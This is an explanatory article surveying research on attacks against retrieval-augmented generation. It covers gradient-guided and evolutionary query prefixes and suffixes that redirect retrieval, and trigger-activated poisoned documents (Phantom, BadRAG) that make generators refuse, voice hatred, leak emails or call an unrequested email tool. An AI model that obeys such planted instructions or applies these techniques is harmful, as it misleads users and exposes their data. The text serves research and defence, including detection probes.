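# Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation through the user's query and through the documents, and why the query is often out of reach

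## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where it can be attacked

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents, called the corpus. A component called the retriever searches the corpus and fetches documents for the question, and the language model, called the generator, writes its answer from them. Developers build search engines, coding assistants and chatbots this way, partly because they can correct or extend the information a system uses by changing its documents instead of retraining its model.

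Two texts from outside the model shape each answer: the user's question, or query, and the retrieved documents. An attacker can interfere with either. Query manipulation means changing another person's query before it reaches the retriever. Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents so that the retriever returns them and they distort the answer. A stranger can often publish a web page that a RAG system later collects, but it is much less obvious how they could change someone else's query. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of corpus poisoning, calls tampering with queries "rarely feasible in realistic, open-domain settings". How far that judgement holds depends on how the system handles the query and who the attacker is.

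### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their corpus was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Before anyone asks a question, an encoder, which is a neural network that reads text, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts get embeddings that lie close together. The system stores these embeddings in an index.

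Their retriever came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). It uses one encoder for passages and another for questions, and each turns a text into an embedding of 768 numbers. The retriever embeds the user's question and looks for the passages with the nearest embeddings. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate the gain over keyword search with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The passage that answers it names the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword search has trouble connecting "bad guy" with "villain", but a trained encoder can give the two phrases similar embeddings.

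A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product: multiply the first number of u by the first number of v, do the same for every other position, and add up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The retriever computes a score for each document and keeps the k best:

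R_k(q, D) = the k documents d in D with the highest sim(E(q), E(d))

Here q is the query, D the corpus, E the encoder and sim the chosen similarity measure. The generator receives only these top-k documents. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k set to 5 or 10.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the query has the embedding (1, 0), the corpus holds three passages, and k = 1. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

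| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 | 0.96 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 | −0.60 |

The retriever returns only A, so B and C have no influence on the answer. An attacker can displace A by changing the query. If added words turn the query's embedding toward B, B overtakes A after a turn of about 35 degrees, and when the embedding reaches (0.6, 0.8), B scores 1.00 and A scores 0.80. The attacker can also leave the query alone and plant a fourth passage with the embedding (1, 0), which scores 1.00 and is returned instead of A. With k = 2, the generator would receive both A and the planted passage.

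The system computes a planted passage's embedding when it indexes the passage, usually before the victim has asked anything, so the attacker has to guess where future queries will fall in the embedding space. An attacker who alters the query instead can aim at passages already in the index.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. Some retrievers use the dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so a passage can score higher by having a longer vector as well as by pointing in the right direction. If B is stretched to (1.2, 1.6), its cosine with the query stays at 0.60, but its dot product rises to 1.20 and beats A's. This is consistent with *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024), which attacked nine retrievers and found that those ranking by dot product were more vulnerable than those ranking by cosine.

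After retrieval the system assembles a prompt. Chen and colleagues write this step as

p = p_sys ⊕ R_k(q, D) ⊕ q

where p_sys is the operator's standing instructions and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The generator reads p and produces the answer. (The original design of Lewis and colleagues differed here: the generator read the question with one document at a time, and the system combined the resulting probabilities.) A generator also carries knowledge from its training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. A planted document that reaches the prompt therefore has a chance to change the answer, and the generator may still answer from elsewhere.

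### The places an attacker might reach

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, condense the whole process into one line:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

The generator F produces the answer y from the query q, the documents that the retriever R selects from the corpus D, and an instruction prompt P. An attacker might try to change the query, the corpus, the prompt, the retriever, or the generator.

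The query appears twice in this formula, so changing it can alter both which documents the retriever selects and what the generator reads. The instruction prompt appears once, after retrieval, so in this formula changing it cannot affect which documents are selected. But many people use an instructional prompt as a reusable template that they add to their query before sending it. The retriever then processes the template too, which makes the template's author a possible attacker.

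Tran and colleagues regard insert-only access to the corpus as the realistic assumption, meaning that the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. Attacks on the retriever and the generator usually tamper with training. An attacker can train a retriever to fetch chosen documents whenever the query contains a certain trigger, or fine-tune a generator to misbehave when a retrieved document contains a trigger. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, point out that this is hard when the operator uses a model released by a company such as Meta or Google. That leaves the query, the instructional prompt and the corpus as the places where an attacker could act without touching a model.

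Researchers are inconsistent about whether an attacker can change the user's query. *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks, assumes an attacker who can influence documents and send queries to the system but cannot control the model's parameters or the user's prompt. Yet it includes a method that appends a short sequence to the user's input so that the retriever fetches factually wrong documents. This method is hard to reconcile with the assumption unless someone other than the user handles the input before it reaches the retriever.

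### Four relations to a query

Much of the confusion about what is feasible comes from running together four different things an attacker may have.

An attacker can write their own query, like any user, and this is enough for some purposes, such as extracting private documents from a corpus. But the system returns the answer to the person who asked, so to mislead someone else through the query, the attacker has to alter that person's query.

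An attacker may instead know the query's exact words without being able to change them. Zou and colleagues use the example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Many people will ask something like this on their own, and an attacker who predicts the wording can prepare a document for it in advance. A weaker attacker knows only the topic, and expects questions about a public figure or a product but cannot tell how people will phrase them. The weakest attacker knows nothing about the query and hopes the attack will work on whatever users ask. Attacks built without knowing which queries users will send are called query-agnostic.

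Two of the studies have their own names for these relations.

| The attacker's relation to the query | Ben-Tov and Sharif | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writes or alters it | outside their threat model | query tampering |
| Knows its exact words | "Knows All" | instance-level knowledge |
| Knows its topic | "Knows What" | topic-level knowledge |
| Knows nothing about it | "Knows (Almost) Nothing" | no prior knowledge |

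The lower rows of the table are less clear-cut than they look. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built their documents from a broad set of training queries and tested them on queries they had held back. Ben-Tov and Sharif classify this attacker as knowing almost nothing, while Chen and colleagues classify it as having topic-level knowledge, because it needs a set of queries to start from. The attacker in *MIRAGE* has no such set and generates synthetic queries instead. But it still chooses which document to falsify, and only queries about that document's contents count, so the attacker determines the subject of the queries, though not the queries themselves.

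An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three levels of knowledge on a corpus of 8.8 million web passages, with full access to the retrievers. When they knew the exact query, one passage planted for each query ranked first for all 50 sampled queries on all nine retrievers. When they knew only the topic and had half of its queries as a sample, at least one of ten planted passages reached the top ten for more than half of the remaining queries on six of the nine retrievers. When the queries could be on any subject, they had 25,000 sample queries, and at least one of a hundred planted passages reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries on most retrievers.

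All of these experiments leave the user's query unchanged. Zhong and colleagues say that a reason to take corpus poisoning seriously is that an attacker can change what a retriever returns by adding passages, without having to alter every query. They mention query manipulation as a separate method of attack but did not study it.

### Access to the system and the search for text

Papers also classify attackers by their access to the system. A white-box attacker can see the internals of the component under attack, such as a retriever's parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot. Definitions of black-box access vary, however. Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker query the retriever and see the documents it returns, but *PoisonedRAG* does not.

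An attacker's access to the system and knowledge of the query vary independently. In the black-box setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker cannot see the retriever but knows the question word for word. Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who has all the retriever's parameters but has never seen the test queries. A black-box attack can therefore still depend on a demanding assumption about the query.

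White-box access matters mainly because it lets an attacker search systematically for text with a chosen embedding. This search is difficult because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way around this for text classifiers. It uses the gradient, which describes how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, to estimate the effect of every possible replacement from one forward and one backward pass, instead of running the model separately for each one. Zhong and colleagues adapted the idea to retrieval. Their search starts from an ordinary passage, picks one token (a word or part of a word), and estimates how much replacing it with each token in the vocabulary would raise the passage's similarity to a set of queries. The estimate is (e_new − e_old) · g, where e_new and e_old are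 the model's vectors for the new and old tokens and g is the gradient at that position. The search then measures the true similarity for the most promising candidates, keeps the best replacement, and repeats the process with another token. In their experiments, it ran for 5,000 steps. GASLITE, the method of Ben-Tov and Sharif, replaces several tokens per round, averages the gradient over slightly different versions of the text, and discards candidates that would become different tokens when converted to text and back. The same kind of search can move a query's embedding instead of a passage's if the attacker can add text to the query.

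The passages this search produces are often gibberish, and they tend to work only on the retriever that guided the search. When Zhong and colleagues tested passages made for one retriever on a closely related one, the passages succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries. Between different families of retrievers, they never succeeded. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the white-box assumption by arguing that many real systems use public retrievers, one of which had been downloaded more than 300 million times by February 2025.

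### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tested queries on which the attacker gets the intended result. The definition of that result varies by study. Zhong and colleagues count a success when at least one planted passage appears among the top 20 documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif require one in the top ten, which is a stricter test. Neither measure involves the generator. Zou and colleagues count a success when the final answer contains the false answer that the attacker chose. They checked this automatic count by hand and got similar results. In one test with GPT-4 as the generator, the success rate was 97% by the automatic count and 92% by the human count.

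An attack can get its planted texts retrieved and still rarely change the answer. Zou and colleagues tested the method of Zhong and colleagues on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question and k = 5. The planted texts took nearly all of the retrieved places (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means all of them), but the generator gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions. Planting bare copies of the question filled every place and changed 3% of the answers. Zhong and colleagues designed their method to get text retrieved, not to produce a particular answer, so the 1% doesn't mean it failed at its purpose. But judged by retrieval alone, both attacks would look almost completely successful. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining retrieval success and generation success separately and counting an attack as successful only if it achieves both.

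## Attacks that add text to the user's query

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, developed a version of Zhong and colleagues' token-by-token search that works on queries instead of poisoned passages. Their method, Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP), searches for a few tokens to put in front of the query so that the retriever returns a passage the attacker chose and drops the one that holds the answer. The attacker doesn't change the corpus, and the chosen passage can be an ordinary, accurate entry. The answer is wrong because that passage is about something else. In one example, a user asks why the chemist Richard R. Ernst won the Nobel Prize, and the prefix makes the retriever return a passage about Ernst Otto Fischer, who won it for different work.

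### How GGPP finds a prefix

The attacker begins with the victim's query, the correct passage and a target passage. To find which tokens of the target passage matter most to its embedding, GGPP hides one token at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. The tokens whose absence moves it furthest become the starting prefix, because they are likely to pull the query's embedding toward the target. A good start matters because there are so many possible prefixes. Mistral-7B, one of the language models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² five-token prefixes.

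GGPP then improves the prefix by replacing tokens. The gradient suggests promising replacements, and GGPP keeps one if it lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the prefix still is from doing its job. In its cosine form the loss is

L(a) = 1 − cos(e_target, E(a ⊕ q)) + λ cos(e_correct, E(a ⊕ q))

where a is the prefix, q the query, E the encoder, and e_target and e_correct the embeddings of the two passages. The loss falls as the query moves toward the target passage and away from the correct one, and λ sets how much the second movement counts. The search ends when the target passage is in the top k and the correct passage is not. Hu and colleagues used this formula with one of their four embedding models. For the other three they used a loss built on squared distances, which has the same two aims.

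In the earlier example with passages A, B and C, the query starts at (1, 0), A is the correct passage, B is the target, and k = 1. With λ = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.36. If the search finds a prefix that moves the query to (0.6, 0.8), B scores 1.00 and A scores 0.80, so the loss falls to 0.80. The system then retrieves B instead of A, although no document has changed.

With k = 2, however, the generator would still receive A, which ranks second. The λ term is meant to push A further down, but giving it too much weight causes a different problem. The table gives the scores at the query embedding that minimizes the loss for each of three values of λ.

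| Query embedding | A (correct) | B (target) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no prefix | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.8), best for λ = 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| (0.18, 0.98), best for λ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| (−0.57, 0.82), best for λ = 1 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.5, A falls to third place and B stays first. At λ = 1, the query moves so far from A that it passes B and ends up next to C, a passage the attacker never chose. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral-7B on film data, though they used the squared-distance loss there. The target reached the top ten for 43.2% of queries at λ = 0.1, 51.5% at 0.5, 41.6% at 1 and 20.7% at 2. Their main experiments used λ = 1, so a better-tuned attack would probably have done somewhat better than in the results below.

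### How often the prefixes worked

The experiments used four datasets of 1,000 entries each, covering film actors (from IMDB), basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. Hu and colleagues generated both questions and passages from database fields, so the passages in a dataset follow the same pattern and differ mainly in names, dates and similar details. Such passages probably lie close together in the embedding space, which may make them easier to swap than passages in a mixed corpus.

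Three of the embedding models, GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, are text generators, and the researchers averaged their internal states to get an embedding. Salesforce built the fourth, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, for embedding text. The attack needed a prefix of ten tokens on that model and five on the others. The table gives the share of queries for which the target passage reached the top ten.

| Dataset | GPT-J-6B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
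|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.6% | 41.6% | 45.7% | 22.5% |
| Basketball players | 59.6% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 28.9% |
| Books | 63.8% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 19.8% |
| Nobel laureates | 77.9% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 71.6% |

These rates cover only queries for which the retriever found the correct passage before the attack. This excluded almost half of the IMDB queries for GPT-J-6B, which had the correct passage in its top ten only 51.5% of the time, while SFR-Embedding-Mistral had it every time. The 88.6% therefore comes from a retriever that few people would deploy, and the last column is a better guide to a working system. The attack succeeded there on 20% to 29% of queries in three datasets and on 71.6% in the fourth, so a good embedding model does not reliably prevent the attack.

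Hu and colleagues adapted two jailbreaking methods to retrieval, and GGPP did much better than both. With Mistral-7B, neither adapted method brought the target into the top ten for more than 7.3% of queries on any dataset.

All of these rates measure retrieval, so the researchers measured wrong answers in a separate test on 300 celebrities, in which the language models answered without retrieving anything. The prefixes changed many answers. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information protected the models at first, but the attackers could include that instruction when searching for prefixes. It then made little difference with GPT-J-6B and Qwen-7B, though it still lowered the success rate considerably with Mistral-7B. These results are weak evidence of how often a retrieved target passage would lead a generator to a wrong answer.

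### Detecting the prefixes

Hu and colleagues also built two detectors, called probes, that examine a model's internal activity while it reads the query. The SATe probe uses the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The ACT probe uses only the last layer's activations, which it feeds to a logistic regression classifier. For each dataset, the researchers took 100 queries with GGPP prefixes and 100 with harmless prefixes made from words in the correct passage. They trained the probes on 60% of these queries and tested them on the rest.

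The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked query a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. SATe scored between 91.3% and 100%, and ACT between 86.4% and 100%. ACT was much faster, taking 1 to 3 milliseconds per query, compared with 19 to 71 for SATe.

Half of the test queries were attacks, which makes the detectors look more precise than they would be where attacks are rare. On IMDB with Mistral-7B, ACT caught 96.2% of attacks and 97.6% of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 2.4% of harmless queries. If one query in a thousand were an attack, the same detector would raise about 25 false alarms for every attack it caught. An operator could still use it to trigger a precaution that takes little compute, such as searching again without the first few words, but blocking every flagged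 query would annoy many ordinary users. The probes were also trained only on GGPP prefixes, so their scores don't show how well they would detect text from a different search method.

### Searching without gradients

GGPP needs the encoder's gradients, which a company that runs a closed system does not give out. Wang and Yu (2025), in *DeRAG*, replaced them with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by trial and error. Each candidate is a short suffix, a string of tokens added after the query. To make a new candidate, the method takes three existing ones and computes

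m = s_a + F(s_b − s_c)

where s_a, s_b and s_c are the candidates' tokens as vectors and F is a scaling factor. It converts the result back into the nearest real tokens, mixes these with the tokens of a fourth candidate, and keeps the mixture if it scores at least as well as that fourth candidate did. The score is

L(s) = max(0, τ_k − sim(E(q ⊕ s), e_target))

where τ_k is the similarity of the document in k-th place. The loss reaches zero exactly when the target enters the top k. In the three-passage example with k = 1, it starts at 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 and reaches zero at (0.6, 0.8). Unlike GGPP's loss, it also registers what happens to C. If the query drifts to (−0.57, 0.82), the loss jumps to 0.68 because C has taken first place.

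Wang and Yu call this a black-box attack, and it works without gradients. But it needs a similarity score for every suffix it tries, and a typical chatbot shows users only an answer. It also needs many trials, averaging between 361 and 1,256 steps, depending on the dataset, with five-token suffixes and embedding-based retrieval. A version that looked for the shortest possible suffix took up to 3,403 steps. Wang and Yu note that the count falls to dozens or hundreds if a whole generation of candidates counts as one step, but the attacker still has to score every candidate.

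The DeRAG paper compared its attack with GGPP on four datasets, using 1,000 documents and 100 queries from each. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the shortest-suffix version of DeRAG brought the target into the top ten for 57.3% of queries, against 45.8% for GGPP and 11.5% for random suffixes. On MS MARCO, a set of web searches, both attacks reached 100%, but random suffixes reached 76%, so that result reflects the retriever's instability more than the quality of the attacks. The retriever was BERT-base, a general-purpose encoder not trained specifically for retrieval. Switching to BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, gave no protection, and the shortest-suffix version succeeded on 81% to 99% of queries.

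Wang and Yu then measured the effect on answers, using 500 questions each from SQuAD and NQ-Open, two question-answering datasets. They tried to bring an unrelated passage into the top ten with a five-token suffix and, where that worked, to raise it to first place. They scored the answers by exact match, the share that agree word for word with a reference answer.

| | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
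| Target reached first place | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| Target reached the top ten but not first place | 42.0% | 91.4% |
| Target stayed out of the top ten | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| Exact match before the attack | 32.2% | 78.2% |
| Exact match after the attack, all questions | 23.6% | 66.6% |

On NQ-Open, the attack got the target passage into the top ten for all but one question, but exact match fell by less than 12 percentage points. The other nine passages could still be useful. On SQuAD, the damage looks much worse for questions where the target passage ranked first, with exact match at only 5.3%. But Wang and Yu compare those questions with the average for all questions before the attack, and the questions on which the attack succeeded may already have been harder. They also don't report how random suffixes affect answers, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the target passage and how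 much from the five words added to the query. Because the target passages were unrelated to the questions, the experiment shows that the attack makes answers worse, but not that an attacker could choose the wrong answer.

The claim that the suffixes are almost impossible to detect is weaker. A RoBERTa-based detector caught only 0.62% of attacked queries at a 2% false-positive rate, but its AUROC was 0.20, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing. It usually rated attacked queries as less suspicious than clean ones, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.80. Wang and Yu did not try the GGPP probes. A person might also notice the suffixes, since they mostly consist of obscure words unrelated to the question.

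### Typing errors and rewordings

Queries often change by accident, and several recent studies have measured the effect on RAG. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested queries with typing errors and queries reworded by a language model. On Natural Questions with BGE, a widely used embedding model, 64.6% of the relevant passages reached the top five for the original queries. This fell to 50.0% with errors in 10% of the words and to 34.4% with errors in 25%. More formal wording lowered it by only about three points. When the researchers gave the generators the correct passages directly, the generators mostly handled the errors, which suggests that much of the harm happens in retrieval.

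*QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of misspelled queries on retrieval and generation separately. In some runs only the retriever received the misspelled query, and in others only the generator did. Correcting the query for either one improved the answers, and correcting it for both gave the best results, so an altered query can do harm at both stages.

Accidental changes to the query also affect newer systems that decide whether to search and what to search for. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that spelling errors lowered one such system's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require several facts. People's own rewordings sometimes did comparable damage. They changed one model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases, and the search queries that the systems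 wrote drifted away from the subject over successive steps. GGPP and DeRAG have not been tested on this kind of system. Both choose their added tokens on the assumption that the retriever embeds exactly the text the attacker prepared, and a model that writes its own search queries might drop those tokens or dilute their effect.

None of these studies involves an attacker, and Jang and colleagues say their rewordings don't cover deliberately adversarial inputs. A typing error shifts the query's embedding in an unplanned direction. This may push the correct passage out of the top k, but which passage replaces it is a matter of chance. GGPP and DeRAG are designed to retrieve one particular passage. As a rough indication of the difference, random suffixes in the DeRAG experiments brought the target passage into the top ten for 12% to 15% of queries on three of the four datasets, while the shortest-suffix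 attack did so for 52% to 57%.

An attacker who could alter other people's queries and only wanted their searches to fail would not need an optimised prefix, since the robustness results suggest that misspelling a quarter of the words would already do much of the damage. Optimising the prefix also lets the attacker control which passage replaces the correct one.

### What the attacker must have

Both methods compute their text for one query and one target. Neither paper reports testing whether a prefix or suffix found for one query works on another.

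| Requirement | GGPP | DeRAG |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's query | exact wording | exact wording |
| A chosen passage | the target and the correct passage | the target |
| Access to the retriever | gradients, and results to confirm success | similarity scores for hundreds or thousands of trials |
| Power to insert text | 5 or 10 tokens before the query | usually up to 5 tokens after the query |
| Power to change the corpus | none | none |

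Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker using GGPP needs to know only the target passage and the correct passage, not the whole data store, "which makes the attack practical". The claim about what the attacker needs to know is partly right, because the loss uses only those two passages and the encoder, and anyone can read both passages if the corpus is something like Wikipedia. But an attacker who knows only those two passages cannot tell when another passage ranks above them. To know when to stop, the attacker has to see the retriever's results or have a good copy of the corpus.

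An experiment by Wang and Yu suggests that it helps to know the scores of competing documents. They tried to raise a passage from 100th place to first using two different losses. The first used only the similarity between the query and that passage, and it succeeded on 1% to 7% of queries. The second also used the competing documents' scores, and it succeeded on 23% to 31%. GGPP's loss falls between the two because it accounts for one competitor, the correct passage.

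An attacker who knew nothing about the data store would still have to get the prefix into someone else's query, and this is the weak point in the claim that GGPP is practical. Hu and colleagues do not describe anyone who could do this. Users have no reason to put strange words in front of their own questions, and an outsider usually has no way to edit them. DeRAG removes the need for gradients but has the same requirement. The question of who could insert the text gets more attention only with later methods such as PIDP-Attack and AIP.

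Timing makes the requirement even harder to meet. The added text depends on the exact query, so an attacker who intercepts a question has to finish the search before passing the question on, unless they predicted its wording and prepared the text in advance. Wang and Yu report search times of 40 to 51 seconds for one version of DeRAG, apparently for a single query, and a user would probably notice a delay that long.

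## Poisoned documents activated by words in the query

GGPP and DeRAG need new text for every query. A trigger attack instead relies mainly on a document that the attacker plants in the corpus. The system retrieves this document only when a query contains a chosen word or pattern, called the trigger. One document can affect many queries that contain the trigger. People whose queries lack it get normal answers, so the poisoning may go unnoticed for a long time.

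An artificial trigger is text that rarely appears in a query unless somebody inserts it, such as a meaningless pair of letters or an odd grammatical construction. A natural trigger is something users type unprompted, such as a brand, a person's name or a political topic. Papers use q ⊕ τ for a query q with either kind of trigger τ added, and this notation doesn't show who added it.

### One document and one word

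*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses natural triggers, which are words that users are likely to mention. The attacker picks one and plants a single document that spoils the answers to queries containing it. The main setting is a chatbot that searches the files on a user's own computer, where a spam email or a malicious download could deliver the document. The attacker doesn't need to know what other files are on the computer but, in the basic version of the attack, has full access to the retriever and the generator.

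The planted passage contains text that gets it retrieved and a command that tells the generator what to do. For generators that resist the command, it also contains a string that weakens their safety training. To find the retrieval text, the researchers took a set of ordinary queries, made a copy of each with the trigger appended, and minimized

L_ret = (1/n) Σ [ sim(E(p), E(q_i)) − sim(E(p), E(q_i ⊕ τ)) ]

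where p is the planted passage and q_1 to q_n are the ordinary queries. The loss falls as the passage becomes less similar to the plain queries and more similar to the same queries with the trigger. The two queries in each pair differ only in the trigger, so the search favours text that matches the trigger and not the subject of any one query. The search itself uses HotFlip's token replacements.

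Suppose someone asks how long a console warranty lasts, and the query has the embedding (1, 0). Adding the word "Xbox" changes its embedding to (0.28, 0.96). The corpus holds passages A, B and C from the earlier example and a planted passage at (0.28, 0.96), and the retriever returns k = 2 passages.

| Passage | Score without "Xbox" | Score with "Xbox" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.94 |
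| C | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| Planted | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Without "Xbox", the retriever returns A and B. With it, the retriever returns the planted passage and B. The loss for this pair of queries is 0.28 − 1.00 = −0.72. But the loss measures the gap between two scores, and a wide gap doesn't guarantee a high rank. A planted passage at (−0.6, 0.8) would have a lower loss, −1.20, yet it would score only 0.60 with "Xbox", far behind B. (On a retriever that ranks by dot product, a longer vector could make up the difference.)

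The attack also depends on how far the trigger moves a query's embedding, and many words don't move it enough. Chaudhari and colleagues tested 198 words from MS MARCO queries and called a word viable if the retrieval attack succeeded more than once. About half the words were viable. The researchers could predict viability reasonably well from the distance between the average embedding of queries with the word and that of queries without it. They also tried passages that simply repeated the trigger, but for the three triggers they tested, these passages never reached the top five results.

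### How well Phantom worked

The main tests used Contriever, an open-source retriever, with k = 5 and the MS MARCO corpus. The researchers had appended the trigger to queries while searching for the passage, but they tested the passage on real queries that already contained the trigger. They used 25 queries for each trigger and averaged three runs. Across six triggers, all brands or celebrities, the retriever failed to retrieve the planted document for at most 10.7% of queries.

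They also tested four triggers on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, with Vicuna-7B as the generator. In some tests the document contained an instruction to refuse to answer, and in others an instruction to express hatred of the trigger.

| Trigger | Dataset | Refusal: document retrieved | Refusal: success | Biased opinion: document retrieved | Biased opinion: success |
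|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nfl | Natural Questions | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 90.0% |
| olympics | Natural Questions | 83.3% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| basketball | HotpotQA | 96.5% | 96.0% | 89.3% | 62.7% |
| disney | HotpotQA | 92.0% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 78.6% |

The refusal rates probably overstate the effect of the attack. When the trigger was "olympics", the generator refused more queries than the number that retrieved the poisoned document, so some refusals apparently had another cause. On MS MARCO, Vicuna-7B refused 13% to 33% of queries before any attack, and Gemma-7B refused about half. With "spotify" as the trigger, the attack raised Gemma-7B's refusals only from 57.3% to 66.7%.

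The biased opinions are better evidence, because on MS MARCO none of the generators produced them without the attack. "Basketball" had the lowest success rate, and most of its failures happened after retrieval. Even a successful attack could be fairly harmless. Llama 3 8B reached 96.0% on "LeBron James", the highest rate for this objective, but it often output a statement of hatred and then answered the question properly.

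The researchers also tried the refusal attack on larger generators whose internals they could not see. It succeeded on 51% to 68% of queries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 11% to 25% with GPT-4. Changing the retriever hindered the attack more than changing the generator did. A passage made for Contriever ranked in the top five results 16% of the time on a fine-tuned version of Contriever and never on two other retrievers. But a passage made with queries from MS MARCO still worked on all the tested queries from Natural Questions. The attacker therefore needs a good idea of which retriever the victim uses, but does not need a sample of the victim's queries.

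Chaudhari and colleagues last tested their attack on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that runs RAG on a personal computer. NVIDIA doesn't disclose which retriever it uses, so they designed their documents for Contriever and hoped they would also work on NVIDIA's retriever. They first added one file with the trigger "Xbox" to the application's default collection of gaming material. The retriever ranked the file first, and the generator, Mistral 7B, produced text expressing hatred of Xbox, as commanded. They then used about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron and the trigger "credit". A question about personal finance without that word did not retrieve the planted file. A similar question containing the word did, and the generator printed the retrieved emails.

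These demonstrations cover a few queries and have no success rate, and the poor transfer in the other experiments makes it hard to say how typical they are. The emails are also printed on the screen of the person who already has them, so an attacker would benefit only if the assistant could send the text elsewhere. In 64% of cases in a separate test with Llama 3 8B and the trigger "Marilyn Monroe", the planted document got the generator to use an email tool that the user hadn't asked for.

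### Groups of related words

An attacker who chooses a single trigger word misses users who ask about the same subject in other words. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore used groups of related terms in *BadRAG*. For the US Republican Party, they collected frequent terms from news sites and Wikipedia, such as "Trump", "Red States" and "Pro-Life". A query containing any term in the group should retrieve a planted passage.

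They search for the passage by contrastive training, which makes matching items more similar and other items less similar. A query with a trigger counts as a match for the passage, and queries without one count as mismatches. The training changes only the words of the passage, and the retriever stays as it is. For one triggered query the loss is

L = −log [ exp(E(q ⊕ τ) · E(p)) / ( exp(E(q ⊕ τ) · E(p)) + Σ_i exp(E(q_i) · E(p)) ) ]

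The fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0 when the passage scores far higher with the triggered query than with every ordinary query q_i. Phantom's loss averages the scores of the ordinary queries, so a single query near the passage has little influence. In BadRAG's loss, the exponentials give the greatest weight to the nearest ordinary queries, which are most likely to retrieve the passage by accident.

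Terms on one topic can have quite different embeddings, so a single passage cannot lie close to all of them. Xue and colleagues first made a passage for each term, then grouped passages with similar embeddings and optimized one merged passage for each group. Ten merged passages ranked first for 98.2% of triggered queries on Natural Questions. When each passage was instead optimized to match the whole set of terms, ten passages ranked first for 29.6% of these queries, and 200 passages for 71.5%. The paper describes ten passages as 0.04% of the corpus, which fits its SQuAD corpus of 23,215 passages, but they are about 0.0004% of the 2.6 million passages in Natural Questions.

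Contriever was again the easiest target. On Natural Questions, a planted passage reached the top ten for 99.9% of triggered queries with Contriever, 74.9% with ANCE and 16.9% with DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues. Fewer than 0.5% of queries without a trigger retrieved a planted passage with any of the three retrievers.

BadRAG also has two ways to influence the answer. Some planted passages make the retrieved material appear private, so that the generator's safety training leads it to refuse. This raised GPT-4's refusal rate on Natural Questions from 0.01% to 74.6%. Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5% of the time, which Xue and colleagues attribute to its stronger safety training. Other passages place a short optimized prefix before real but one-sided news articles, in which a check for false statements would find little wrong. These passages raised GPT-4's share of negative answers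 from 0.22% to 72.0% for queries about Donald Trump and from 3.01% to 79.2% for queries about TikTok.

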